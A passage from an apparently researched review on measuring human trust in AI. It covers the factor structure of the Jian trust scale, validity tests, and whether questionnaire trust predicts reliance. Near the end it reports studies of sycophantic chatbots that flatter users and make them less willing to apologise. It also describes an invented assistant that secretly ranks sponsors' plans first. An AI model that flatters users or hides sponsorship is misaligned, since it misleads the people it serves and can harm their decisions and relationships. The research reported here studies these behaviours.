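N is the number of people. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of correlations between items minus the number of freely estimated values. A one-factor model of 12 items has 66 correlations and 12 loadings to estimate, so df is 54. A two-factor model has one more value to estimate, the correlation between the factors, so df is 53. If a model is correct, χ² should be close to df and the RMSEA close to zero. In one of their studies, McGrath and colleagues fitted a two-factor model to the answers of 270 people and got a χ² of 156.38. The RMSEA is √[(156.38 − 53) / (53 × 269)] = 0.085, which they round to 0.09.

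Two other indices are common. The CFI (comparative fit index) compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline model in which no items are related. A CFI of 0.95 means the model's misfit is 95% lower than the baseline's. The SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts.

Most researchers take their cutoffs for these indices from a 1999 article by Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler. These cutoffs are rules of thumb, and a model can meet one but not another.

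### One factor or two

The most thorough test of the Jian scale with AI is the chatbot and vehicle study by Scharowski and colleagues. They registered their predictions before collecting data. Each of the 1,485 participants saw one AI that worked and one that failed, which produced 2,970 completed questionnaires.

| Index | Limit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
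| CFI | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |

The one-factor model fails on every index. Scharowski and colleagues recommend using the scale with two factors and strongly advise against a single score. But their two-factor model meets the CFI cutoff by only 0.002, and its RMSEA is well above the limit they set. Two factors therefore describe the answers better than one, but they may still not describe them well.

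The remaining misfit may have a fairly harmless cause. Some items probably correlate more strongly than their shared factor explains because they mean nearly the same thing. In the military data, "deceptive" and "underhanded" correlate at 0.76, while the loadings from the two-factor solution imply only about 0.67. A pair like this raises the RMSEA but is not evidence that the scale measures a third attitude.

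The trust and distrust averages correlated at −0.70, which Scharowski and colleagues contrast with the −0.95 that Jian and colleagues found. But Jian and colleagues calculated their correlation across words rather than people, so the two results don't really conflict.

The −0.70 correlation also depends on the videos. Almost everybody who watched a failing AI reported low trust and high distrust, which strengthens the negative correlation when all the videos are analysed together. Among people who watched the same video, the correlation was about −0.46, calculated from the averages and standard deviations for each video. So two viewers of the same chatbot could report similar trust but differ considerably in distrust. Random error explains only part of that difference, since coefficient alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

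### What trust should and should not correlate with

Factor analysis examines only the relations among the items. To find out whether a factor represents trust, researchers have to relate it to something outside the questionnaire. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) is the classic account of how to do this. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with independent measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. A trust questionnaire that correlates 0.95 with a questionnaire about liking lacks discriminant validity, even if it also correlates well with other measures of trust.

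Campbell and Fiske's central point was that every score reflects a method as well as a construct. To separate the two, a researcher needs at least two constructs and at least two methods. Suppose people fill in questionnaires about how much they trust and like a chatbot, and an interviewer who hasn't seen the answers then rates each person's trust and liking. The invented results are:

| | Trust, questionnaire | Liking, questionnaire | Trust, interviewer |
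|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, questionnaire | 0.75 | | |
| Trust, interviewer | 0.45 | 0.40 | |
| Liking, interviewer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

(A full matrix also has each measure's reliability on the diagonal, as Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains.)

The trust questionnaire correlates more highly with the liking questionnaire (0.75) than with the interviewer's ratings of trust (0.45), although 0.45 alone would suggest modest convergent validity. The interviewer's trust ratings also correlate almost as highly with the liking questionnaire (0.40) as with the trust questionnaire. These results would be weak evidence that the questionnaire measures trust. Marsh et al. proposed updating the method by calculating the matrix from factors instead of raw scores, so that random error does not weaken the correlations.

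Scharowski and colleagues had several constructs but only one method. After the Jian scale, participants filled in a questionnaire about situational trust, meaning trust in this system in this situation, and another on which they rated positive and negative feelings such as enthusiasm and distress. Scharowski and colleagues report these correlations:

| | Trust average | Distrust average |
|---|---|---|
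| Situational trust | 0.85 | −0.78 |
| Positive feelings | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Negative feelings | −0.32 | 0.46 |

The 0.85 correlation is good convergent evidence if situational trust is much the same thing as trust. But Scharowski and colleagues chose situational trust as something related to trust but distinct from it, and they point out that the correlation is below 1. Two imperfect measures of the same thing would also correlate below 1. If the situational questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, correcting for random error in both questionnaires gives 0.85 / √(0.94 × 0.90) = 0.92, which suggests that they measure nearly the same thing.

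The distinction between situational and general trust may still be sound. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* reports that situational trust is separable from general trust in automation. For example, a driver with years of experience could trust her car in general but not in fog. The people in the video study knew each system only from one short recording, so they had no other experience from which to form a more general opinion.

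The moderate correlations with feelings are more reassuring, because they show that the trust score isn't simply a record of mood. But every measure in the study was a set of ratings, and each participant completed them all within a few minutes. This shared method may be one reason the measures agree, although it doesn't guarantee agreement, as Yamani and colleagues found with two trust scales.

### Groups that ought to differ

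In a known-groups test, researchers compare groups that should differ on what the scale is meant to measure. For Thurstone and Chave's scale, these were church members and people who don't go to church. Here, one group saw AI systems that worked and the other saw systems that failed. Whether the system worked accounted for 45% of the variance in trust scores and 41% of the variance in distrust scores. The type of system, chatbot or vehicle, accounted for about 1% or less.

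These effects are very large. For the chatbot, the two groups' average trust differed by about two standard deviations, while their positive feelings differed by only about 0.3. A questionnaire that showed no difference in trust between these groups would be useless for research on AI.

But the test is easy to pass because the failures were so blatant. Any questionnaire that lets people criticise a chatbot would distinguish one that says the sky is blue from one that says it is brown, whether the items were about trust, intelligence or value for money. Borsboom's condition requires differences in trust to cause the differences in scores, and the test shows only that differences between the videos caused them. The viewers also had nothing at stake, so if trust requires vulnerability, there may have been little trust to measure.

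McGrath and colleagues ran a subtler test in one study, varying an AI's integrity in written stories. In one version, a phone-plan assistant listed the best plans first. In another, it put sponsors' plans at the top without telling the customer. Scores on the Jian scale differed by 2.5 standard deviations. This suggests that the scale responds to dishonesty as well as incompetence, but the customer in the sponsored version also ended up with a needlessly expensive plan, so some readers may have marked the assistant down for the bad result rather than the hidden sponsorship.

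A harder test would hold the results constant and vary only the honesty. It should also include a change that isn't expected to affect trust, because scores that respond to every change are uninformative. Testing smaller differences would also help, because researchers usually want to know whether an explanation or a new interface changes trust slightly. A scale that can distinguish a working chatbot from an absurd one may still miss a change that small.

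### Other tests of the Jian scale

Randall Spain and colleagues tried to validate the scale in 2008, eight years after its publication. According to Wright and colleagues, 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and filled in the scale three times. Sebastian Perrig and colleagues tested the scale in 2023 with an AI system that valued property. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* reports a test of a translation with two samples of adults.

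| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spain and colleagues | 60 | Two correlated factors fitted better than one factor or two unrelated ones |
| Perrig and colleagues | Users of a property valuation AI | Two factors, acceptable only without two of the items |
| Chinese version | 310 and 508 | Two factors with all 12 items |
| Wright and colleagues | 91 | Two factors, correlating 0.56 or 0.69 |
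| McGrath and colleagues | 270 and 270 | Two factors; no one-factor model tested |
| Scharowski and colleagues | 1,485 | Two factors fitted better than one |

The agreement is impressive because the systems range from a simple monitoring aid to self-driving cars, but some of the individual tests are weak. One of the checks in the HRI Scale Database is whether a scale's developers had at least ten people per item. For 12 items that means 120 people, and Spain and colleagues had half that many. Perrig and colleagues' system always behaved well, so they didn't test the scale on an AI that deserves distrust.

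Wright and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the two factors when they used all 503 questionnaires, and 0.69 when they used only each person's first. They write that two factors fit the data well, but the chi-square test they cite rejected the model in both analyses. The RMSEA calculated from their figures is about 0.08 in each. Before the analysis, they removed questionnaires with similar answers to the trust and distrust items. This probably made trust and distrust look more like opposites than they were, so it strengthens their case that one factor is too few.

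Results for some items differ between tests. "I am wary of the system" loaded about equally on both factors in McGrath and colleagues' first study (0.40 and 0.48), but fitted better with the distrust items in their second. "I am familiar with the system" had the lowest loading in Spain and colleagues' data (0.34) and in the military data. Wright and colleagues suggest rewording or dropping it.

### One score, two scores or three items

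McGrath and colleagues found two factors but still averaged all 12 items because the whole scale had high internal consistency, with an alpha of 0.94. That reason is inadequate because alpha can be just as high when the items fall clearly into two groups, as they do in the military data. The 66 correlations among the 12 items in those data average 0.55, which also gives an alpha of 0.94.

Consider two invented users of a general-purpose chatbot. One averages 6 on the trust items and 6 on the distrust items, because the chatbot writes excellent poems and invents scientific references. The other has a mild opinion in both respects, with averages of 4 and 3.2. Their single scores are

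- (7 × 6 + 40 − 5 × 6) / 12 = 4.33
- (7 × 4 + 40 − 5 × 3.2) / 12 = 4.33

A company that saw only the 4.33 would treat these users alike. The first has a specific complaint that the company could fix, and the second may just need more experience with the chatbot.

Scharowski and colleagues use the example of poems and references to argue that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, but the example fits a single dimension almost as well. A user may trust a chatbot completely for poems and not at all for references. Two short questionnaires, one about each task, would describe this person better than a trust score and a distrust score for "the AI" as a whole.

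Separate scores can also make real effects harder to detect. Wright and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people worked with a program that helped them classify potential threats. In one condition, the program filled in missing parts of its reasoning and showed what it had inferred. In another, participants had to supply those parts themselves. Average trust was lower when participants supplied them (4.50 versus 5.16), and average distrust was higher (2.55 versus 2.14). The single score showed a clear drop (p < 0.01). With separate scores, the difference in trust was only marginally significant and the difference in distrust was not significant.

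In this reanalysis, the conditions moved trust and distrust in opposite directions. Wright and colleagues regard this as support for separate scores, but it is what people who think trust and distrust are opposites would predict. Researchers lose little by reporting the two averages alongside the single score. If all three lead to the same conclusion, readers don't have to decide first whether trust and distrust are opposites.

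McGrath and colleagues also offer a short form for studies that measure trust repeatedly. Its three items about the AI are "I am confident in", "I can trust" and "is reliable". They chose these partly because they correlated highly with the total score and with intentions to use the AI. The short form separated good and bad phone-plan assistants at least as well as the full scale. For performance, the difference was 2.1 standard deviations on the short form and 1.6 on the full scale. For integrity, it was 1.9 and 1.8.

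All three items come from the trust factor, so the short form avoids the dispute by leaving out distrust. Its scores aren't interchangeable with scores on the full scale. The badly performing assistant averaged 2.66 on the short form and 3.45 on the full scale, although McGrath and colleagues had assigned people to the two versions at random. Switching versions partway through a project would therefore change the scores even if trust stayed the same. The three items are also very similar. Their alpha of 0.97 implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so one item would do almost as well when time is short.

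### Two attitudes or two kinds of sentence

There are theoretical reasons to expect trust and distrust to be separate dimensions. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that both help people cope with uncertainty, trust by letting them take a risk without dwelling on what could go wrong, and distrust by leading them to protect themselves. Roy Lewicki and colleagues developed this into a scheme in which a person can be high or low on each. Scharowski and colleagues add that brain imaging studies link trust to areas involved in reward, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

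But every trust item on the Jian scale is favourable to the system, and every distrust item is unfavourable. Favourable and unfavourable items often form separate factors even when nobody thinks they measure different things. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened with questionnaires about the usability of software and the look of websites.

A habit of agreeing with statements is enough to produce the effect. Suppose there is only one attitude, T, and people also differ in how readily they agree, A, which is unrelated to T. Favourable answers then reflect T + A. Unfavourable answers, once reversed, reflect T − A. The correlation between the two factors is

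(variance of T − variance of A) / (variance of T + variance of A)

If the habit varies one-fifth as much as the attitude, this is 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67, close to the higher of the two figures in the military data. The lower figure, 0.56, would require the habit to vary a little over a quarter as much. People may also misread unfavourable items, or hesitate to call a machine "underhanded" even if they think little of it.

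Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust researchers have a theory that calls for two factors, whereas usability researchers had none. The theory makes two factors plausible, but neither it nor better fit can show what produced these two. An alternative model could have one trust factor behind all 12 items and another factor for whatever the five unfavourable items have in common, such as their wording. This model can reproduce every correlation that the trust-and-distrust model can, so it will never fit worse.

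The correlations with feelings are also inconclusive. Distrust was more closely related to negative feelings than trust was, and less closely to positive ones. A single attitude measured with different amounts of random error wouldn't produce this pattern, because the measure with more error would be less closely related to both kinds of feeling. But people's habits in using the rating scale could produce it, because the questionnaire about feelings also consists of favourable and unfavourable words. People who are reluctant to choose high numbers for anything unpleasant will give low ratings to both "deceptive" and "distressed".

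The experimental results look more like one dimension, because trust fell by about as much as distrust rose. Participants rated the inaccurate chatbot 2.57 points lower on trust and 2.50 points higher on distrust than the accurate one. For the vehicle, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05 points. This is weak evidence against two dimensions, since Scharowski and colleagues designed the videos to change both trust and distrust. However, nothing in their study changed one without the other.

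A more decisive study would separate wording from content. It would need distrust items that distrustful people disagree with, such as "I would feel comfortable leaving the AI unchecked", and trust items that trusting people disagree with, such as "I would hesitate to depend on the AI". If the statement about leaving the AI unchecked groups with "I am wary of the AI", content matters more than wording. If it groups with "The AI is dependable", the case for a separate distrust factor becomes much weaker. Such items are hard to write because it is not obvious how feeling no distrust differs from feeling trust, but trying to write them would be useful because supporters of two dimensions would have to say which statements express which.

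An experiment could also help. If information raised distrust but left trust unchanged, a habit of agreeing could not explain the result, since random assignment would make that habit equally common in each group. Researchers would have to choose the information carefully, since telling people that a chatbot has lied will raise ratings of "deceptive" simply because the word describes the facts.

Similar doubts apply to questionnaires about trust in people and institutions. Mancini, Moroney and Howieson (2025) observe in *A general factor for trust* that many self-report measures of trust have several dimensions, and that it is unclear whether these dimensions are statistically distinguishable.

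### How often studies report such evidence

Scharowski and colleagues, citing a survey by Vereschak and colleagues, write that most studies measuring trust in AI do not report the quality of their questionnaire. They also cite Ueno and colleagues' finding that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust. By early 2024, the article that introduced the Jian scale had more than 1,400 citations on Google Scholar, but Wright and colleagues could point to only one earlier factor analysis of the scale.

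The problem is not specific to AI. In their 2020 article *Measurement Schmeasurement*, the psychologists Jessica Flake and Eiko Fried use the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a study's measures, and therefore about its conclusions. Readers can't see many of these decisions because the paper doesn't mention them. Flake and Fried list questions that researchers should answer in print, including what the construct is, why they chose the measure, how they turned the answers into a score, and whether and why they changed any items. Researchers who used the Jian scale could answer all of these in a paragraph, including whether they reversed the distrust items and averaged all 12 items.

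Factor analysis often needs more participants than a study has. Scharowski and colleagues used a rule of thumb of 20 observations for every value the model estimates. A two-factor model of the Jian scale estimates 25 values, counting the error variance of each item, so under this rule it needs 500 observations. Many laboratory experiments have a few dozen. The researchers recommend that smaller studies publish the answers to individual items, so that others can combine the data from several projects and run the factor analysis on the combined data.

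## Whether reported trust predicts reliance on AI

Most of the evidence on trust questionnaires compares ratings with other ratings. Comparing ratings with behavior is a harder test, and psychologists applied it to attitudes of all kinds long before people rated their trust in chatbots.

### Attitudes and behaviour in general

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, yet only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to ask each place whether it would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

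People often cite this result, published in 1934, as evidence that attitudes don't guide behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that this is a misreading, because LaPiere understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way and was challenging the assumption that questionnaire answers reveal it. The comparison is also flawed, because whoever answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, and the question in the letter was about a whole group, while the desk clerk faced two particular people travelling with a white American.

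In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed more than 40 studies that measured both an attitude and a related behaviour. The correlations between the two were often close to zero and seldom above 0.30. He found little evidence that people have stable attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein replied in 1977 that many of these studies had compared things that didn't match. A behaviour is a particular action towards a particular target, in a particular context and at a particular time. They argued that an attitude predicts it well only if the question about the attitude is equally specific. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard published a neat demonstration two years later. They asked women about their attitudes and then recorded whether the women used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. Use of the pill correlated

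- 0.08 with attitude to birth control,
- 0.32 with attitude to the pill,
- 0.53 with attitude to using the pill, and
- 0.57 with attitude to using the pill in the next two years.

Most trust questionnaires use general items such as "I can trust the AI", which specify no action, context or time. But a researcher may want to predict something specific, such as whether a nurse will follow a dosage recommendation on a night shift. The nurse's answer to "I would follow this program's advice on doses for my own patients" should predict this much better. Alternatively, researchers can keep the general question and record many behaviours. Fishbein and Ajzen found in 1974 that general attitudes to religion correlated only weakly with single religious acts, but above 0.6 with an index of 100 of them.

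Later reviews found stronger correlations between attitudes and behavior than Wicker's did. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.38. Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín reported an average of 0.52 in 2006, with higher correlations among people who had direct experience of the thing they were judging. By this rough standard, a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 between reported trust in AI and reliance on it would be normal for an attitude. The correlation will probably be lower among people who know the AI only from a short video and answer only general questions about it.

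### Trust questions and a money game

Economists ran a similar test on trust between people. In 2000 Edward Glaeser and colleagues published a study of Harvard students who had answered survey questions such as whether most people can be trusted. Some of the students then played a trust game in pairs. The first player could send the second up to $15, which the researchers doubled, and the second could return some of the money. The survey questions about trust poorly predicted how much the first player sent. Questions about past conduct, such as how often students lent money to friends, predicted it better. The trust questions were better at predicting how much the second player returned, which is a measure of trustworthiness.

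By contrast, Ernst Fehr and colleagues combined a similar game with a representative survey in Germany in 2003 and found that some of their trust questions correlated well with the amounts people sent. So Glaeser's result may depend on the questions or on his unusual sample.

In a second reply, Paola Sapienza and colleagues argued in 2013 that the amount a person sends in the game depends partly on how much they believe will come back, and partly on their generosity and willingness to take risks. In their data, the usual survey question mostly reflected the belief. According to *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), Fabrice Murtin and colleagues similarly found that survey answers and behaviour in games both correlated with how trustworthy people expected others to be, but that the behaviour also reflected willingness to cooperate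 in that particular encounter.

If Sapienza and Murtin are right, a weak correlation between survey answers and the money people send in a trust game doesn't discredit the survey. Someone who thinks well of strangers but dislikes taking risks will give a high rating and send little, and the rating will accurately reflect their opinion of strangers while the amount reflects their caution.

### Reported trust and the use of machines

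*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the main review for automated systems, concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In the review, "dependence" means acting on a system's recommendation or switching the system on, which is close to what other researchers call reliance.

Colleen Patton had reviewed the same correlation a year earlier in the first chapter of her dissertation. There Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, gives an average correlation of 0.15, so that trust would account for about 2% of the differences in dependence. (The chapter's discussion says 0.13. Weighting the 25 correlations in her table by sample size gives about 0.16.)

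The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but this range exaggerates the disagreement because some samples are very small. The 0.71 comes from an experiment with six people, and a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. Another correlation from six people in the same publication is −0.16. Correlations from larger samples are less extreme but still differ, with 0.30 and 0.09 in one study of 360 people. Some studies also contribute several correlations from the same participants, so the 25 correlations provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

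Patton found a stronger relationship between trust and monitoring, or how much people look at the automation. The average correlation was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more watched it less. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the average comes from only two studies, with 35 and 6 participants, so it needs a proper test before anyone relies on it.

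These correlations compare different people who use similar automation. Another test is to change the automation and see whether trust and dependence change together. Patton and Wickens found that when automation became more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, though this comparison depends on how one converts points on a rating scale into units of behaviour. By contrast, in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, dependence rose in the group whose automation improved during the experiment and fell in the group whose automation got worse, but trust ratings did not change with reliability in either group. Participants had to answer before they saw the automation's advice, which may have affected how they judged it.

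In a US Army study, military aviators' reported trust did not predict how long they used automation, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted a prompt to do so (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*). The 17 aviators handled four tasks at once in a simulator and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% reliable in others. They filled in the Jian trust scale after each trial. Workload did predict whether they accepted a prompt. They rated it at 20.8 on average when they accepted and 15.9 when they didn't.

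Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect, because even a sample correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, so they may not have noticed which version they had in five-minute trials.

### Fifteen decisions about students

These studies concern alarms, simulators and vehicles. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested whether reported trust predicts reliance on an AI that gives advice about people. They recruited 298 participants online and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 real second-year students, and judged whether each student was on track to graduate or likely to drop out. An AI also gave a prediction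 for each student. The researchers had fixed its predictions in advance so that it was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), which is about as accurate as people are at this task. Participants learned how well they had done only at the end.

About half the participants saw the prediction immediately. The other 146 first made their own decision, then saw the prediction and made a final decision. In each group, some participants also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction. After the last case, everybody filled in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire.

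Spillner and colleagues measured reliance in two ways. The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that matched the AI's prediction, averaged 73%. The switch rate, the share of initial disagreements after which the participant adopted the AI's answer, averaged 35%. The switch rate could be calculated only for the 146 people who decided twice.

| | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust and agreement rate | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
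| Reported trust and switch rate | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Agreement rate and switch rate | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

They conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct constructs. Both correlations with trust are well below the 0.50 or 0.70 that researchers usually expect from two measures of the same thing.

It is tempting to read the 0.70 as a sign that the two behavioural measures agree with each other and the questionnaire is the odd one out. But the behavioural measures share some of the same decisions. Every time a participant switches to the AI's answer, that decision also counts as agreement. If m is the share of cases in which the participant's first choice already matches the AI, s is the switch rate, and nobody abandons a choice the AI has just confirmed, then

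agreement rate = m + (1 − m) × s

A higher switch rate therefore automatically raises the agreement rate, so a correlation of 0.70 between them is much less impressive than the same correlation between a questionnaire and a separate record of behaviour would be.

The formula also implies that the agreement rate can make one participant seem far more reliant on the AI than another just because the first agreed with it more often to begin with. If two participants both switch in 35% of disagreements, but one initially agrees with the AI in 80% of cases and the other in 40%, their agreement rates are 87% and 61%, although they gave the AI's advice the same weight when it contradicted them.

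Participants rated their trust after making all 15 decisions, so the correlation cannot show that trust led them to follow the AI. They may have come to trust it because they followed it. Patton cites an early suggestion by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to. To test whether trust predicts reliance, researchers should measure trust after participants have some experience with the AI but before the decisions used to measure reliance.

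### Correcting for random error

Random error makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the trust scores in the experiment with students have a reliability of 0.90 and the agreement rates have a reliability of 0.60. The corrected correlation is then

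0.25 / √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.25 / √0.54 = 0.34

After the correction, reported trust and reliance share about 12% of their variance (the square of their correlation), compared with 6% before it. On these assumptions the relationship is still weak.

The 0.60 is a guess, though, and it is probably too high. Suppose that every participant had exactly the same tendency to agree with the AI, with a 73.3% chance of agreeing in each case. Over 15 cases, luck alone would spread their agreement rates with a standard deviation of

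√(0.733 × 0.267 / 15) = 0.114

Spillner and colleagues observed a standard deviation of 0.125, only slightly larger than luck alone would produce under this simple model. On that basis, most of the difference between participants is luck, and the reliability of the agreement rate is below 0.20. The true reliability must be higher, because the AI's advice was more convincing in some cases than in others, which reduces the variation from luck. If the reliability is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.48, or 23% shared variance, which is close to the averages in research on other attitudes.

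So the weak correlation may owe as much to the behavioural measure as to the questionnaire. Researchers routinely report coefficient alpha for trust scores, but a count of 15 decisions needs the same scrutiny. They could calculate the agreement rate separately for odd and even cases and check how closely the two halves correlate. More decisions per person would also help. (The correction estimates how closely trust and reliance are related without random error. It doesn't make anybody's score a better guide to their next decision.)

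The correlation is also low because all 298 people used the same AI, so the differences in their trust came mainly from differences between the people. If half of them had used an obviously bad AI, the correlation in the combined sample would have been much higher, just as pooling people who saw a working AI with people who saw a failing one strengthened the correlation between trust and distrust.

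### A poor questionnaire or one cause among many

Even a corrected correlation of 0.34 or 0.48 leaves most of the variation in reliance unexplained. One explanation is that the questionnaires don't measure trust very well. They may mostly record liking, a general opinion of technology, or a judgement people formed only when asked. The other is that the questionnaires do measure trust, but trust is only one of several things that determine whether people rely on a system.

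There is good evidence that reliance has causes other than trust. Patton's experiments found that people used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. An operator who rates her trust at 6 out of 7 and her self-confidence at 7 may well do the task herself, while one who gives 4 and 2 may use the automation despite trusting it less. Workload can even push trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that a hard task makes people more dependent on help but also makes the automation err more often, and visible errors can reduce trust. People may then keep relying on a system they have good reason to doubt. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also lists risk, the environment and the automation's performance as causes of reliance.

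Even a good trust questionnaire can correlate weakly with reliance. Suppose reliance depends only on trust, self-confidence, workload and perceived risk, which are uncorrelated and equally important. Each then accounts for a quarter of the variance, so a perfect measure of trust would correlate √0.25 = 0.50 with a perfect measure of reliance. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.90 and the behavioural measure 0.60, the observed correlation would be 0.37. If the behavioural measure's reliability were 0.30, it would be 0.26. A correlation of about 0.25 could therefore arise because trust is one of four equal causes and the record of behaviour is short and noisy, even though the questionnaire works well, or because the questionnaire measures something only loosely related to trust.

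To tell these explanations apart, researchers could hold the other causes of reliance constant by giving people a free choice between an AI and an equally convenient alternative, with light work and the same money at stake for everyone. If trust is one cause among several, its correlation with reliance should rise well above 0.25 in these conditions. If the correlation stays low over many decisions, the problem is more likely to be the questionnaire. A second approach is to give people two trust questionnaires and see which better predicts their behaviour. If Madsen and Gregor's faith items, such as believing the system rather than oneself when uncertain, predicted reliance much better than items about reliability did, that would suggest the choice of items matters. A third test, based on Ajzen and Fishbein's advice, is to have participants rate whether they would let the AI decide which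 students get support, instead of whether the AI is dependable.

People may rely on an AI simply because they like it, so even a strong correlation between reported trust and reliance would not show that the questionnaire measures trust rather than liking.

People sometimes rely on systems they don't trust because they are too busy to do otherwise, as the aviators may have been when they accepted prompts. This is a problem for researchers who would rather measure trust by behaviour than by questionnaire. *How Can I Trust You*, a study of automated driving, describes reliance as the behaviour that results from trust, but researchers cannot assume this if they also count such cases as reliance.

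Claims that something affects trust but not reliance need similar care. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) found in an experiment that a more humanlike robot appearance raised trust significantly but had no significant effect on reliance. The standardised effects were nearly the same, however (0.16, p = 0.01 for trust and 0.12, p = 0.07 for reliance), so the result gives no good reason to think that appearance affects one more than the other. Making people wait for the robot reduced trust and reliance by almost identical amounts (−0.73 and −0.72), so the two can change by similar amounts when something affects both strongly.

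### Flattering chatbots

People now ask chatbots for advice about their own lives, where there is often no correct answer to agree with, so the question is whether the chatbot changes what they think or intend to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three experiments with 2,405 participants. A sycophantic AI flatters users or agrees with them too readily.

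In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot. The chatbot treated the conduct of half of them as reasonable and justified, and the conduct of the other half as wrong. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot about 0.4 points more on the MDMT, which runs from 0 to 7. The trust items include "is dependable" and "has integrity", and are listed in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

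Trust and influence appeared to move together in this experiment, but it can't show whether the chatbot with the higher trust ratings was the more influential one. It compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one that gave the opposite advice, and both may have influenced people. If the flattering one made users feel more right and the critical one made them feel more wrong, the difference between the groups would be the sum of the two effects. The researchers had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

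Another of the experiments separates trust from influence better. In it, 801 participants read a reply to an invented conflict. Some believed a person had written it and others an AI, though both groups read the same AI-written replies. Participants who thought the author was human reported more of both kinds of trust on the MDMT, by 0.56 points for performance and 1.09 points for moral qualities. If trust determined influence, the reply should also have swayed them more, making them feel more right when it flattered them and more wrong when it criticised them. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in either case.

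This is fairly strong evidence that trust ratings can change a lot without a change in influence. The ratings may still have been accurate, because a reader can be persuaded by the reasons in a reply without trusting whoever wrote it. Reliance on a dropout prediction is different, because the user often has no way to check the prediction and has to trust the AI.

### Warning labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to lower trust instead. All 2,610 participants talked to the same flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

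The plain label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered ratings of moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered ratings of performance trust by 0.11. They did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people see a chatbot and how much it influences them.

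The results support a weaker conclusion. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than they reduced performance trust. To claim that a label makes no meaningful difference, the researchers had required the 95% interval to exclude an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results on influence for the two explicit warnings, only the effect of the strongest warning on willingness to make amends meets that requirement.

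The changes in trust were also too small for a good test of whether trust affects influence. Suppose that raising trust by one standard deviation raises influence by 0.25 standard deviations. A warning that lowers trust by 0.15 standard deviations would then lower influence by only about 0.04 (0.15 × 0.25). The researchers designed the study to detect effects of 0.15, so it would almost certainly have missed this one.

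Even if trust does affect influence, a company could show with a questionnaire that its warning label made users more sceptical, while those users went on taking the chatbot's side of the story about as often as before. To find out whether a warning protects people, researchers have to measure the influence itself. Even these studies measured it mostly with ratings and stated intentions. The exception is an exploratory analysis in which Cheng and colleagues examined messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among people who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

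### A trust game in six countries

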